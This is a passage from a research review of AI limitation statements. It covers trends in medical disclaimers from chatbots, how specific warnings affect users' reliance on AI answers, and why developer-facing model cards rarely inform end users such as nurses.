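The decline is large, but the yearly averages depend heavily on which models they include. The 2022 average comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. If all nine models counted equally, it contributed about 6.4 points of that year's 7.5% average. The trend within a single company is easier to interpret. Among OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4, 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5.

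Sharma and colleagues also tested models on 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin. They report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% for models from 2023 to 1.05% for models from 2025. The second figure doesn't fit their detailed results, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, included disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Averaging the four models equally gives a 2025 rate of about 10%, which is a much smaller decline.

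The study can't show why disclaimers became rarer, because developers don't publish the relevant details. One speculative explanation is that developers relaxed their caution as accuracy improved, since models that diagnosed the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64). Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher quoted in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, suggests another, also speculative, that companies may be trying to win users' trust.

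### Later counts

Three later studies found that models still very often tell people to see a professional. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 227 real patient questions in July 2025. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten chatbots 25 questions about low back pain in November 2025. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the three, with 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models.

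| Study | What counts | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 models | Explicit disclaimer only | 0.97% |
| Reis and colleagues | Advice to see a professional | 97% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Disclaimer, including "please consult a professional doctor" | 82.8% |
| Flathers and colleagues | Statement that the model is an AI, not a doctor or not qualified | 11% |
| Flathers and colleagues | Advice to see a professional | 85% |

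The definition explains most of the gap between 0.97% and 97%. A model can stop mentioning its limitations but still advise people to see a doctor. That advice may be more useful to patients than a statement of the model's limitations because it gives them something to do.

Disclaimer rates also depend on the questions asked, so figures from different studies can't be joined into a single trend. GPT-3.5 Turbo included an explicit disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers to the mental health questions Sharma and colleagues used, but in no more than 24% of its answers from any of the three perspectives Flathers and colleagues tested (clinician, caregiver and patient). With images, Zhang and colleagues found disclaimers in only 28% of answers, although they used just five cases. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* reports explicit disclaimers in 96.9% of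 GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays, while Sharma and colleagues found rates between 0% and 11.7% when they showed versions of GPT-4o mammograms.

Flathers and colleagues asked 41 models the same questions and did not find a general decline in disclaimers. In answers to people describing their own symptoms, the rate of explicit disclaimers fell from 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. But it was 40% for Grok 4.6, whereas Sharma and colleagues had found no disclaimers from the older Grok 3. Twenty-one of the 41 models included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. Flathers and colleagues accessed the models directly, with no added instructions, so rates in consumer apps may differ.

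A disclaimer in 91% of answers is almost as repetitive as a fixed notice, and so is advice to see a professional, which appeared in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers. The advice can still give patients some indication of how serious their symptoms are if its strength varies, as it did in the study by Reis and colleagues. Only 15 of 308 answers to low-urgency questions told people to seek help urgently, and only 4 of 160 answers to high-urgency questions lacked a clear recommendation to see a professional.

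Disclaimers don't necessarily indicate which answers are likely to be wrong. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten fictional cases to test whether disclaimers were more common where answers were more often potentially harmful. It found almost no linear correlation for DeepSeek R1, so a patient would have had no good reason to consider an answer safer because it lacked a disclaimer.

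## How specific should a limitation statement be?

A disclaimer that appears as often on right answers as on wrong ones can't help users tell them apart. A developer who knows where a system fails can write a narrower disclaimer. Users can apply it more easily, but it is harder to write and leaves more of the system's errors unmentioned.

### One limitation at four levels

Suppose a chatbot often gives the wrong total when it adds up a long list of prices. Its developer could describe this weakness in four ways.

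| Level | Text | What the user must recognize | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | "This chatbot can make mistakes." | Which answers are wrong | That errors happen |
| Task type | "This chatbot is less reliable at arithmetic." | That the request involves arithmetic | How error rates differ between tasks |
| Subgroup | "When it adds more than 20 prices, the total is wrong 3 times in 10." | That the list has more than 20 prices | Which feature predicts the errors, and how often they occur |
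| This answer | "This total covers 34 prices and may be wrong. Check it in a spreadsheet." | Nothing | How to detect a likely error while the chatbot is in use |

Users may not recognize a task's type. For example, someone who asks which of two phone contracts is cheaper may not think of the question as arithmetic. The developer could base a remark about this answer on a program that counts the prices, or on an estimate of the chatbot's confidence. A confidence estimate works even for weaknesses nobody has discovered, but only if the chatbot's confidence is usually low when its answers are wrong.

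Which level is best depends partly on how much a check costs. Suppose that the chatbot gives 1,000 answers.

| Kind of answer | Number | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals of more than 20 prices | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Other arithmetic | 160 | 8 | 5% |
| Everything else | 800 | 16 | 2% |

If an undetected error wastes 30 minutes and a check that catches every error takes 3 minutes, checking saves time only when the error rate is above 10%, so users should check only the long lists. If a check takes 1 minute, the threshold falls to 3.3% and users should check all arithmetic. At 30 seconds it falls to 1.7%, and they should check everything, as a notice about the whole system implies. The narrowest statement is most useful when checking is slow. A user who follows it catches 12 errors in 40 checks but misses the other 24.

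### Few experiments compare the levels

Few published experiments appear to describe the same limitation to different people at different levels of detail. Cabrera and colleagues came close. Both groups that worked with an AI read its overall accuracy, and one also read sentences about subgroups of cases, which clearly helped on only one of six subgroups. But each sentence appeared beside the case it applied to, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the sentence's content from the effect of its placement.

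Bo, Wan and Anderson compared a general reminder with highlighting the uncertain words in GPT-4o's answers. On the logic questions, only the reminder significantly improved appropriate reliance. This counts against the idea that narrower warnings are always better, although the difference between the two effects may be due to chance. Highlighting also doesn't explain what the weakness is.

Comparing the following two studies does not show that specific remarks work better than general ones, because any of several other differences between the studies could explain their results. In the trial by Kıyak and colleagues, a general notice did not detectably change how often medical students switched diagnoses. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found that uncertainty expressed inside an AI's answers to medical questions reduced agreement with it from 80.9% to 74.8%. The students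 had already committed to a diagnosis and rarely changed it. Kim and colleagues' participants were crowdworkers who saw the AI's answer first, on questions that most laypeople couldn't answer unaided, so their reliance had much more room to fall. The studies also counted different things, changed answers in the first and matching answers in the second.

A direct test would randomly assign people to read one of the four texts or none, and give everyone the same questions and the same AI errors. Some of those errors should be ones the narrower texts don't cover, to show whether reading those texts makes people less careful about errors they don't mention.

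### Skepticism, verification and reliance

The closest thing to an overview is *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026). It reviews research on what people do when chatbots that organizations such as airlines or hospitals offer to the public give plausible but false answers. Direct studies of such chatbots are rare, so most of the 18 studies in its summary table come from neighboring settings such as web search, quizzes and simulated advice.

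Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings, which are among the easiest measures for an organization to adopt, have the weakest and most mixed effects. They consider information about where a system tends to fail more promising but little tested.

The "promising" part depends mainly on two studies. The review credits the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues with improving error verification and appropriate reliance in three domains. That is too generous, because few subgroups benefited and the experiment did not record whether anyone checked an answer. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) changed the wording of a language model's explanations to match the model's internal confidence, which brought people's confidence closer to the model's real accuracy. This study supports remarks about particular answers rather than descriptions of subgroups.

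None of the studies varied the subject of the questions to see whether people check some kinds of content more closely. If a study uses only medical questions, for example, any extra caution could be a response to medicine or to something else in the experiment. There is therefore almost no evidence on whether naming a type of task makes people more careful with that task in particular.

The review may be most useful for separating skepticism, verification and reliance. Skepticism means recognizing that an answer may be wrong or need checking. A user who reads the remark about 34 prices may doubt the total, add the prices again, and then decide whether to use the chatbot's figure. The user's new sum may also be wrong, so Blanchard and colleagues distinguish attempted from successful verification. People can also skip steps, for instance by rejecting the total without checking it.

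All 18 studies in the review examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined skepticism, according to the review's classification. Researchers therefore often can't tell why a statement fails to change reliance. A more specific statement might help users who never doubted the answer, but users who doubted it and had no practical way to check it need a source or a tool instead.

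In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues (2025) that the review describes, a warning about AI as a source of information reduced people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims an AI had generated.

### Can people act on the statement?

Cabrera and colleagues propose three principles for writing descriptions. A description should be actionable, so that users know whether and how to override the AI. It should also be simple, meaning short and easy to interpret and remember, and significant, meaning that it concerns a behavior that is common or has serious consequences. They followed all three when writing their own descriptions, so their experiment can't show what happens when a description violates one. Other studies provide some evidence on each principle.

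The study by Kim and colleagues is relevant to the first principle. Its 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could consult any source they liked. Most also saw AI answers, half of them wrong, based on real responses collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. In two groups, half of the AI's answers opened with an expression of uncertainty, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but...").

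| What participants saw | Final answers matching the AI's | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without uncertainty | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Some answers with first-person uncertainty | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Some answers with impersonal uncertainty | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person uncertainty significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy compared with the same answers without it. Impersonal wording had smaller, nonsignificant effects, but the two wordings did not differ significantly on either measure. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of people who saw the first-person wording mentioned the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw the impersonal wording. The others more often blamed conflicting sources or a difficult question. A developer who wants users to doubt the AI should therefore probably avoid wording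 that implies the uncertainty comes from the question.

The remarks indicated that an answer might be wrong, but not what the right answer was, which participants could find by searching. Participants in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of uncertain answers and 23% of the others. They also rated their confidence in the uncertain answers lower (3.44 compared with 3.88 on a five-point scale). The remarks thus seem to have made participants both more skeptical and more likely to check answers, although the search figures are self-reported. Clicks on the AI's linked sources did not increase.

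People still over-relied considerably on the AI when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. On questions the AI got wrong, people without an AI were right 65% of the time, compared with 33% for people who saw its answers without uncertainty. When a wrong answer came with first-person uncertainty, 52% of final answers were right. The first-person wording also made people less inclined to use the system again, which might discourage a company from adopting that wording.

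### Simple patterns and crowded screens

Cabrera and colleagues based the second principle on two earlier studies. The first, *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), tested which error patterns people can learn. Crowdworkers played a game in which an AI judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Accepting a correct judgment earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Players could also request the right answer, which earned nothing, so accepting paid off only when the AI was more than 80% likely to be right. Each version of the game had 25 players, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter.

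Players did better when the AI's errors followed one rule, such as "red squares", than when they followed two, such as "red squares and small circles". Scores also tended to fall when the objects had more visible features. But scores rose as a single rule gained conditions and became narrower, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors becoming more specific. A simple description should perhaps contain a single rule, even if the rule has several conditions.

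Consistency mattered even more. When the AI made mistakes only on objects that matched the rule, players' choices improved over time, even if it was sometimes right about them. When it was wrong about 85% of matching objects and 15% of all others, players chose correctly only about half the time and hardly improved. The payoffs may be part of the reason. If the AI made no errors on objects that didn't match the rule, accepting its judgment on one of them earned 4 cents. If it was wrong about 15% of them, accepting its judgment earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16, or 1 cent, so players gained little from telling the two kinds of object apart.

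Real AI systems usually make some mistakes everywhere, as the invented chatbot does. This makes their weaknesses hard to discover through use, so it helps to describe them in writing. One player, whose AI was always wrong about small circles, at first noticed the problem only with red ones, was then surprised by blue ones, and made most of their own mistakes in the first 45 rounds. One sentence at the start could have explained the pattern. But the experiment shows only which patterns are hard to discover from feedback. It didn't test which descriptions are hard to apply, because the players read none.

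The second study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), concerns the amount of detail. In its four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the model overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

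People who saw the formula had the information they needed to anticipate this error, and the researchers used the same formula to choose the test apartments. But in the first two experiments, people who saw the formula corrected the inflated price less than people who didn't. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price before learning about the model.

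Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the fourth experiment, 800 people again saw predictions with or without the formula. For the two oddest apartments, about half also saw a note that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take this into account. People who saw the note moved further from the model's inflated prices. The formula again reduced corrections among people who didn't see the note, but made no significant difference among those who did.

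The study shows that accurate information on the screen doesn't always help users, and that a short remark about the case can succeed where more general information fails. Participants were not told in the note that the model's price was too high. They apparently worked that out once they noticed the layout. Users couldn't do this in a task they knew nothing about. The study doesn't show that a long list of weaknesses would do the same harm as the formula, because a formula is not a limitation statement.

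### Which answers deserve a remark?

The third principle, significance, is meant to prevent alert fatigue and overload. In the fourth apartment experiment, the note appeared on only two of eight test apartments, and the model was badly wrong about both. Software that looks for unusual cases would also flag some that the model handles well, and those false alarms might weaken people's response to the notes. No study described here varied how many descriptions or remarks people saw, so the best number is unknown.

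Data from Kim and colleagues give a rough idea of when a remark is worth showing. The researchers placed expressions of uncertainty at random, so these were no more common on wrong answers than on right ones. An exploratory analysis compared answers with and without these expressions, separately for right and wrong answers.

| Wording of the uncertainty | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong | Change in accuracy when the AI was right |
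|---|---|---|
| First person | +8.4 points | −3.0 points |
| Impersonal | +15.2 points | −11.7 points |

If these effects held elsewhere, a first-person remark would improve accuracy only on answers with more than a 3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4), or 26%, chance of being wrong. The threshold for an impersonal remark would be 43%. The invented chatbot is wrong on about 30% of long lists, so a first-person remark would improve accuracy there and an impersonal one would slightly reduce it. Either would reduce accuracy if the developer attached it to every answer, because the chatbot is wrong only 3.6% of the time overall. The thresholds are imprecise, but they suggest that a developer should reserve remarks for answers with a substantial chance of error.

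Placing limitation statements where they are needed requires good estimates of how likely the AI is to be wrong. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) reports an experiment in which people saw a classifier's predictions with or without estimates of its uncertainty. The estimates raised people's accuracy slightly (p = 0.049), much less than the predictions themselves did. For language models, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes several studies that highlighted uncertain passages or expressed uncertainty in words. Some kinds of uncertainty information helped people rely on the models appropriately, and others did not.

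A rare failure can also be worth stating if its consequences are serious. If the chatbot converted medicine doses in only five of 1,000 answers and got one wrong, that error could matter more than all 12 wrong totals.

### What specificity costs

Users may assume that a weakness nobody mentions doesn't exist, and the subgroup description of the invented chatbot leaves two-thirds of its errors unmentioned.

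In the study by Kim and colleagues, wrong answers that expressed no uncertainty did not become noticeably more convincing when other answers did express it. Given such answers, people were right 44% of the time in the first-person group and 33% in the impersonal group, compared with 33% among people who never saw any uncertainty. But the expressions of uncertainty were random, and people who found them usually accurate might learn to trust the remaining answers more. A developer could address this by also publishing the error rate for everything outside the description, which is 24 in 960, or 2.5%, for the chatbot. The experiment by Cabrera and colleagues did not test a description combined with this kind of error rate.

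Specific statements also go out of date. "This chatbot can make mistakes" will remain true after almost any update, but the sentence about 20 prices may not. Bansal and colleagues describe a companion study in which updating an AI to a more accurate version could make people working with it perform worse, because the new version made errors where they had learned to trust it. Suppose the old version is right on 90 of 100 cases and users check exactly the ten it gets wrong. The new version is right on 93, but it gets six of the original 90 wrong. Users who keep checking the same ten cases will miss those six errors.

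Cabrera and colleagues suggest publishing new descriptions with a new model. This is easier when the description appears beside the case, because a developer can replace it on the day of the update. People who learned the old description from a manual may keep following it.

General-purpose models also have too many uses to test and list. Users can't fill the gaps in a list by assuming that the model fails only at tasks they find difficult, because it may also fail at tasks they find easy, as Anthis and colleagues point out.

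An organization that uses a general model for one purpose has an easier task. An airline can test its chatbot on refund questions without knowing how well the model performs on unrelated tasks. Cabrera and colleagues propose that quality-assurance engineers and specialists in a field could write descriptions too, and that users could report failures, which others could vote to confirm.

Remarks based on a model's own confidence don't require a list, but they depend on the model recognizing its likely errors. Kim and colleagues cite research from 2022 and 2023 in which language models were often overconfident and their expressions of doubt matched their accuracy poorly. Newer models may do better, but where they don't, users will see a model's most confident errors without any remark.

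## Why does documentation written for developers fail end users?

A developer may measure how often a system fails on particular subgroups and publish the results in a model card, but those results rarely reach the person deciding whether to follow the system's answer. This happens for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. For example, better wording doesn't help someone who never opens the card.

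### What a model card contains

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a document of one or two pages with nine sections. The paper was presented at a conference in January 2019.

| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, license, contact address |
| Intended use | Tasks and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope |
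| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and environments that may affect performance |
| Metrics | Performance measures and decision thresholds |
| Evaluation data | Data used to test the model, and why the developer chose them |
| Training data | Data the model learned from, as far as the developer can disclose them |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
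| Ethical considerations | Risks and sensitive uses |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and advice |

The proposal's most important feature is that developers report results separately for each factor. Mitchell and colleagues were responding to cases like that of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women, which buyers could not have learned from the documentation. A result for one group or environment is almost a description of behavior. If LeafCheck's card included its accuracy on lamp-lit photographs, a developer could turn that figure into a sentence for gardeners.

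Mitchell and colleagues list seven kinds of reader for model cards: AI practitioners, model developers, software developers, policymakers, organizations considering a model, people with some machine-learning knowledge who want to adapt one, and people affected by a model's output. The list has no separate entry for a nurse who has to accept or reject a model's recommendation. Most of the decisions the listed readers make, such as whether to adopt a model and how to build a product around it, come before anyone uses the model at work. The list does include people affected by a model, but *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that cards suit practitioners and regulators better than them.

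### One limitation, read on a hospital ward

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analyzed the model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. According to one card they quote, for a model that summarizes text, information at the end of a text "longer than 1024 tokens may be excluded from the final summary".

This is far more specific than "AI can make mistakes" because it identifies a recognizable subgroup, long texts, and describes what goes wrong. A token is a piece of text that the model processes as a unit, and 1,024 tokens are roughly 770 English words.

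Suppose a nurse uses a hospital tool built on this model to summarize a 1,500-word discharge letter. The summary may cover only the first half of the letter but read as if it were complete. If the letter ends with a changed dose, the nurse could miss it. To prevent that, the nurse would have to find the card, know what a token is, estimate how many tokens the letter contains and realize that the missing part might matter. A warning beside the summary would be more useful: "This tool may ignore everything after the first page and a half. Read the rest of the letter yourself."

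Even that warning could be wrong, because whoever writes the model card can't know how the hospital will use the model. If the hospital's software splits long letters into parts and summarizes each one, nothing is missing, and the warning wastes the nurse's time.

The card dates from 2022 or earlier, and current models accept much longer texts, but descriptions of other limitations leave similar gaps. Another card quoted by Liang and colleagues describes a model trained mainly on biomedical text, whose performance in other fields "may be poorer". A veterinary student with a question about a horse's medication can't tell from this whether the question falls outside biomedicine, how much poorer the answer might be, or where to check it.

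### Users don't open the document

On October 1, 2022, Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models, and 32,111 of them (42.8%) had a model card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so a developer who picks a popular model will usually find a card. But when a hospital's supplier downloads the model, the nurse who uses it never visits the site where the card is posted.

These figures don't show how many end users read cards, and the evidence on that is indirect. In the interview study *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, participants wanted information about an AI system to be available whenever they used it, preferably inside the software. They thought clinicians might otherwise ignore or misunderstand even essential information.

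People who do open a card may not read it for long. One analyst interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022), who uses machine learning at work, said they would lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds if finding what they needed took a lot of effort. At a typical reading speed of 240 words per minute, that is enough time to read 120 to 160 words. The average card in Liang and colleagues' data had 191 words, and cards for the 100 most downloaded models averaged 521.

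A card that few people open can have only a small overall effect, however much it helps those who read it. Suppose users override 40% of wrong answers without reading the card and 60% after reading it. If 3% of users read it, the share overridden among all users rises from 40% to 40.6%. An experiment that makes every participant read the card would measure the 20-point gain among readers rather than the 0.6-point gain among all users.

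Where a description appears therefore matters as much as whether it is published. ONC, the US agency that certifies health-record software, proposed in *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023) that users should get plain-language descriptions of these tools "via direct display, drill down, or link out". A supplier could have complied by providing only a link, even if nurses never clicked it.

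### The figures answer a different question

A model card can accurately report how a model performs on a common test, which is what a developer needs to choose between models. The same card can mislead a nurse who sees an alarm and wants to know how likely that alarm is to be right.

Suppose a model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It catches 80% of cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of patients without sepsis. The developer tested it on data in which half the patients had sepsis, but only 5% of patients on the nurse's ward have it. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients in each setting.

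| | Developer's test | Nurse's ward |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 500 | 50 |
| Correct alarms | 400 | 40 |
| False alarms | 50 | 95 |
| Overall accuracy | 85% | 89.5% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 89% | 30% |
| Patients without an alarm who have sepsis | 18% | 1.2% |

The model is more accurate on the ward than in the test, yet an alarm there is only a third as likely to be right. A nurse who had read "85% accurate" on the card might reasonably expect most alarms to be right, when 7 in 10 are false. Many cards instead give an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right (precision) with the share of cases caught (recall):

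F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it falls from 0.84 in the test to 0.43 on the ward. The lower figure is a sign of a problem, but a nurse can't tell from 0.43 alone what to do when an alarm sounds.

Liang and colleagues found that developers also tend to report only overall results for a test set, although Mitchell and colleagues had proposed breaking them down. Nobody can write a behavior description from a model card that gives only overall results.

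An accurate prediction can still be the wrong basis for a decision. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* describes a model that estimates, when patients are admitted, how likely they are to die in the hospital. The study's one-page fact sheet warns against using these estimates to reserve intensive care for the patients at highest risk, because the predicted risk partly reflects the care that patients go on to receive. In a well-known case from 2015, a model learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death among pneumonia patients, because the hospital had sent those with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A doctor who relied on such a model to allocate beds could have denied patients the treatment that made their risk look low. Accuracy figures would not have revealed this danger, since the predictions could be accurate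 as long as nobody used them this way.

Research suggests that doctors want to know more than how accurate a system is. For *Hello AI* (2019), Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. Before working with the AI, the pathologists wanted to know its strengths and limitations, what its designers had optimized it for, and its "subjective point-of-view", meaning the medical standards built into its judgments. They compared this to what they learn about colleagues they ask for second opinions. A pathologist who knows a colleague tends to grade borderline tumors severely can allow for that when they disagree. The same information about an AI would be a behavior description, but it has no obvious place among the standard metrics on a card. The interviews show what pathologists asked for, which may differ from what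 would improve their diagnoses.

### Limitations are missing or vague

Most model cards contain little useful information, even for a reader who finds them and understands the terms. Liang and colleagues used software to look for the standard sections in all 32,111 cards.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
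| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were most likely to fill in the training section of a model card, which other developers need to reproduce or adapt the model. The share of cards with a training section was also rising by 0.2 percentage points a week, while the shares with sections on limitations and evaluation were falling.

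Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in model cards' limitations sections by topic and found that only 27.2% of the sections discussed limitations of the model, while 30.1% discussed limitations of its data. Since 17.4% of cards had a limitations section, this suggests that fewer than 5% of all cards described a limitation of the model under that heading. The true figure may be higher, since automatic sorting misses some sentences and developers may mention weaknesses elsewhere.

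Limitations sections were better for the most popular models, where 54% discussed the model's limitations. But 89.2% of those sections contained a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production", compared with 11.6% across all cards. Such a disclaimer may protect the developer, but it has the same drawbacks as any general warning.

Vague statements about bias have the same weakness. Before interviewing analysts, Crisan and colleagues showed a card to ten experts in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. One called such statements a "cop-out", because a reader learns only that some bias exists somewhere. Two suggested that a card should state whether anyone had tested the model for bias, so that readers would not mistake an untested model for a fair one.

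Lack of time doesn't fully explain the gaps. For Liang and colleagues' study, a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research wrote new cards for 42 models, averaging about 600 words and 40 minutes per card. However, developers who have never tested a model on separate subgroups would have to do so before they could report the results. An earlier Hugging Face study also found that developers considered the sections on limitations and uses the hardest to write.

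The figures from Liang and colleagues are for 2022. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of them. The sixfold difference between the studies is not a reliable measure of improvement, because the newer study rated the content of a small sample, whereas Liang and colleagues looked for sections in every card, including those of obscure models. Even in the newer sample, several categories that the researchers consider critical appeared in fewer than half the cards, and more than 80% had nothing on interpretability, or how people can understand the model's outputs.

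### The terms are unfamiliar

The clearest evidence that people misunderstand model cards comes from Crisan and colleagues' interviews with 20 analysts who used machine learning in their work but had no formal training in it. Half wrote code at least weekly, and the other half rarely or never did. Each hour-long interview began with the analyst thinking aloud while exploring a real card from Hugging Face.

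The card described a model that labels the sentiment of a sentence as positive or negative. Almost half the analysts couldn't correctly explain this from the card. Four thought the model sorted text into categories in general and didn't know what its outputs would be. One mistook the training data's name for the model's, and another said they would "have a tough time understanding what it does". Three who answered correctly were unsure of their answer.

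These readers failed to identify the model's purpose, which they needed to know before they could judge when to override it. Unlike most end users, they worked with such models, were paid to read the card and had an interviewer's full attention. A nurse or student would probably find the card harder to understand. However, the study was small and used only one model.

Familiar words can also mislead readers, who don't know to look them up. One analyst pointed out that "bias" is a technical term in machine learning and said they had read it as a remark about how the model fitted its data, not about discrimination.

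Technical terms sometimes suit end users better than everyday language. Participants in the study of clinicians' needs recommended statistical terms such as "false positives", because clinicians learn them in training. Three of the ten experts, though, thought that even students of machine learning could struggle with accuracy, precision and recall. The sepsis model's 30% precision could therefore become "7 in 10 alarms are false positives" for a doctor and "7 in 10 alarms are false" for a patient's family.

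### The card describes a model, but people use a product

The developers of the model in Crisan and colleagues' study compressed a general language model into a smaller one called DistilBERT, then trained that to recognize sentiment. One model card described DistilBERT and another described the final version, but two analysts concluded that both were sentiment models. Part of the confusion in the interviews therefore came from how developers build models on top of one another, and clearer vocabulary would not have removed it.

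End users are usually even further from the model. A company may give a language model its own instructions, connect it to a database and filter its answers before customers see them. Each step can remove a weakness or add one. For example, a tutoring app may refuse questions that its underlying model would answer badly, or draw on an outdated textbook that the model's developer has never seen.

A product's error rates also depend on its settings. If a hospital lowers the risk score at which the sepsis model raises an alarm, nurses will get more correct alarms and more false ones, and the rates on the card will no longer apply. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to report their threshold for this reason, but a nurse can't use it without knowing the hospital's own setting.

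System cards solve part of this problem because they cover a released system and its safeguards as well as the model inside it. But a system card for a general chatbot doesn't cover the service that an airline or hospital builds on the same technology. Much of a system card also concerns risks such as misuse, which have little to do with whether a student should trust an answer about the French Revolution.

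### Versions written for users

Several groups have tried to write documentation that more people can use. Their studies mostly measured whether people liked or understood it.

Crisan and colleagues built an interactive card for the sentiment model. It opened with a short summary of the model's purpose and hid technical details until the reader asked for them. Readers could type in their own sentences, see the model's answers and record whether they agreed. They could also see how well the model performed on sentences about different groups of people, with a warning when a group was too small for a reliable result.

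Eighteen of the 20 analysts found the interactive card easier to read and understand than the standard one, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Four felt overloaded by its text, visuals and options. All 20 had already spent time with the standard card, and the interviewer demonstrated the interactive one before they tried it. They may have understood the model better the second time partly because they had seen it before. A fairer comparison would give each card to a different group.

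Many of the features the analysts liked, including the summary, definitions and warnings, would work equally well on a static page. Interaction may also let readers discover weaknesses in the model that are relevant to their own work. Crisan and colleagues hope that it encourages "productive skepticism", which is neither too trusting nor too dismissive, but they did not test whether analysts became better at recognizing the model's mistakes.

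*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) proposed "Model Facts", a one-page label for doctors and nurses. The label is meant to ensure that clinicians know how and when to use a model's output in their decisions, and how and when not to. This purpose is closer to the definition of appropriate reliance than a standard card's purpose is. The authors belong to Duke University's health innovation institute, which writes such sheets for its own machine-learning projects, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*. The sheets include the model's name, version and location, a summary, test results, directions for use and warnings, much like the information that comes with a medicine.

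The label could address several of the causes at once, since it is short, written for clinicians and specific to one hospital's version of a model. Sendak and colleagues argue for the label in a perspective article, but they did not test whether clinicians who have it override more of a model's errors.

Another approach is to compress the information into a graphic label like those on household appliances. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports interviews about labels that rate a model's accuracy, speed, robustness and energy use. Interviewees thought labels could help with decisions and discussed trade-offs, such as accepting higher power consumption when accuracy matters most. These decisions concern which model to choose, and a grade for accuracy is no more useful than a percentage for deciding which of a model's answers to override. Several interviewees did not realize that the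 colors had a meaning until they saw a second label, and some misunderstood which model and test data the label referred to.

Readers could also ask a chatbot their questions. *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* presents example conversations in which a language model answers questions about a tool that predicts heart disease, such as which patients' data its developers used to build it. This could spare clinicians from searching a long document. The examples show that such answers are possible, but not that they help clinicians make better decisions. The chatbot can also make mistakes, so clinicians would need to know when to trust its answers about the tool.

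### An experiment that counted downloads

The 42 new cards on Hugging Face were part of an experiment, which makes it the closest of these studies to a test of what documentation does. All the models were popular but had either no card or one of at most 100 words. Liang and colleagues added the new cards in two batches in November 2022 and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. They also tracked 92 similar models whose cards they left alone, so that they could subtract changes affecting all models:

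effect = change with a new card − change without one

In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose about as much with a new card (2.2%) as without one (2.4%). In the second batch of 16 models, they rose by 29.0% with a new card (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), significantly more than without one (p = 0.01).

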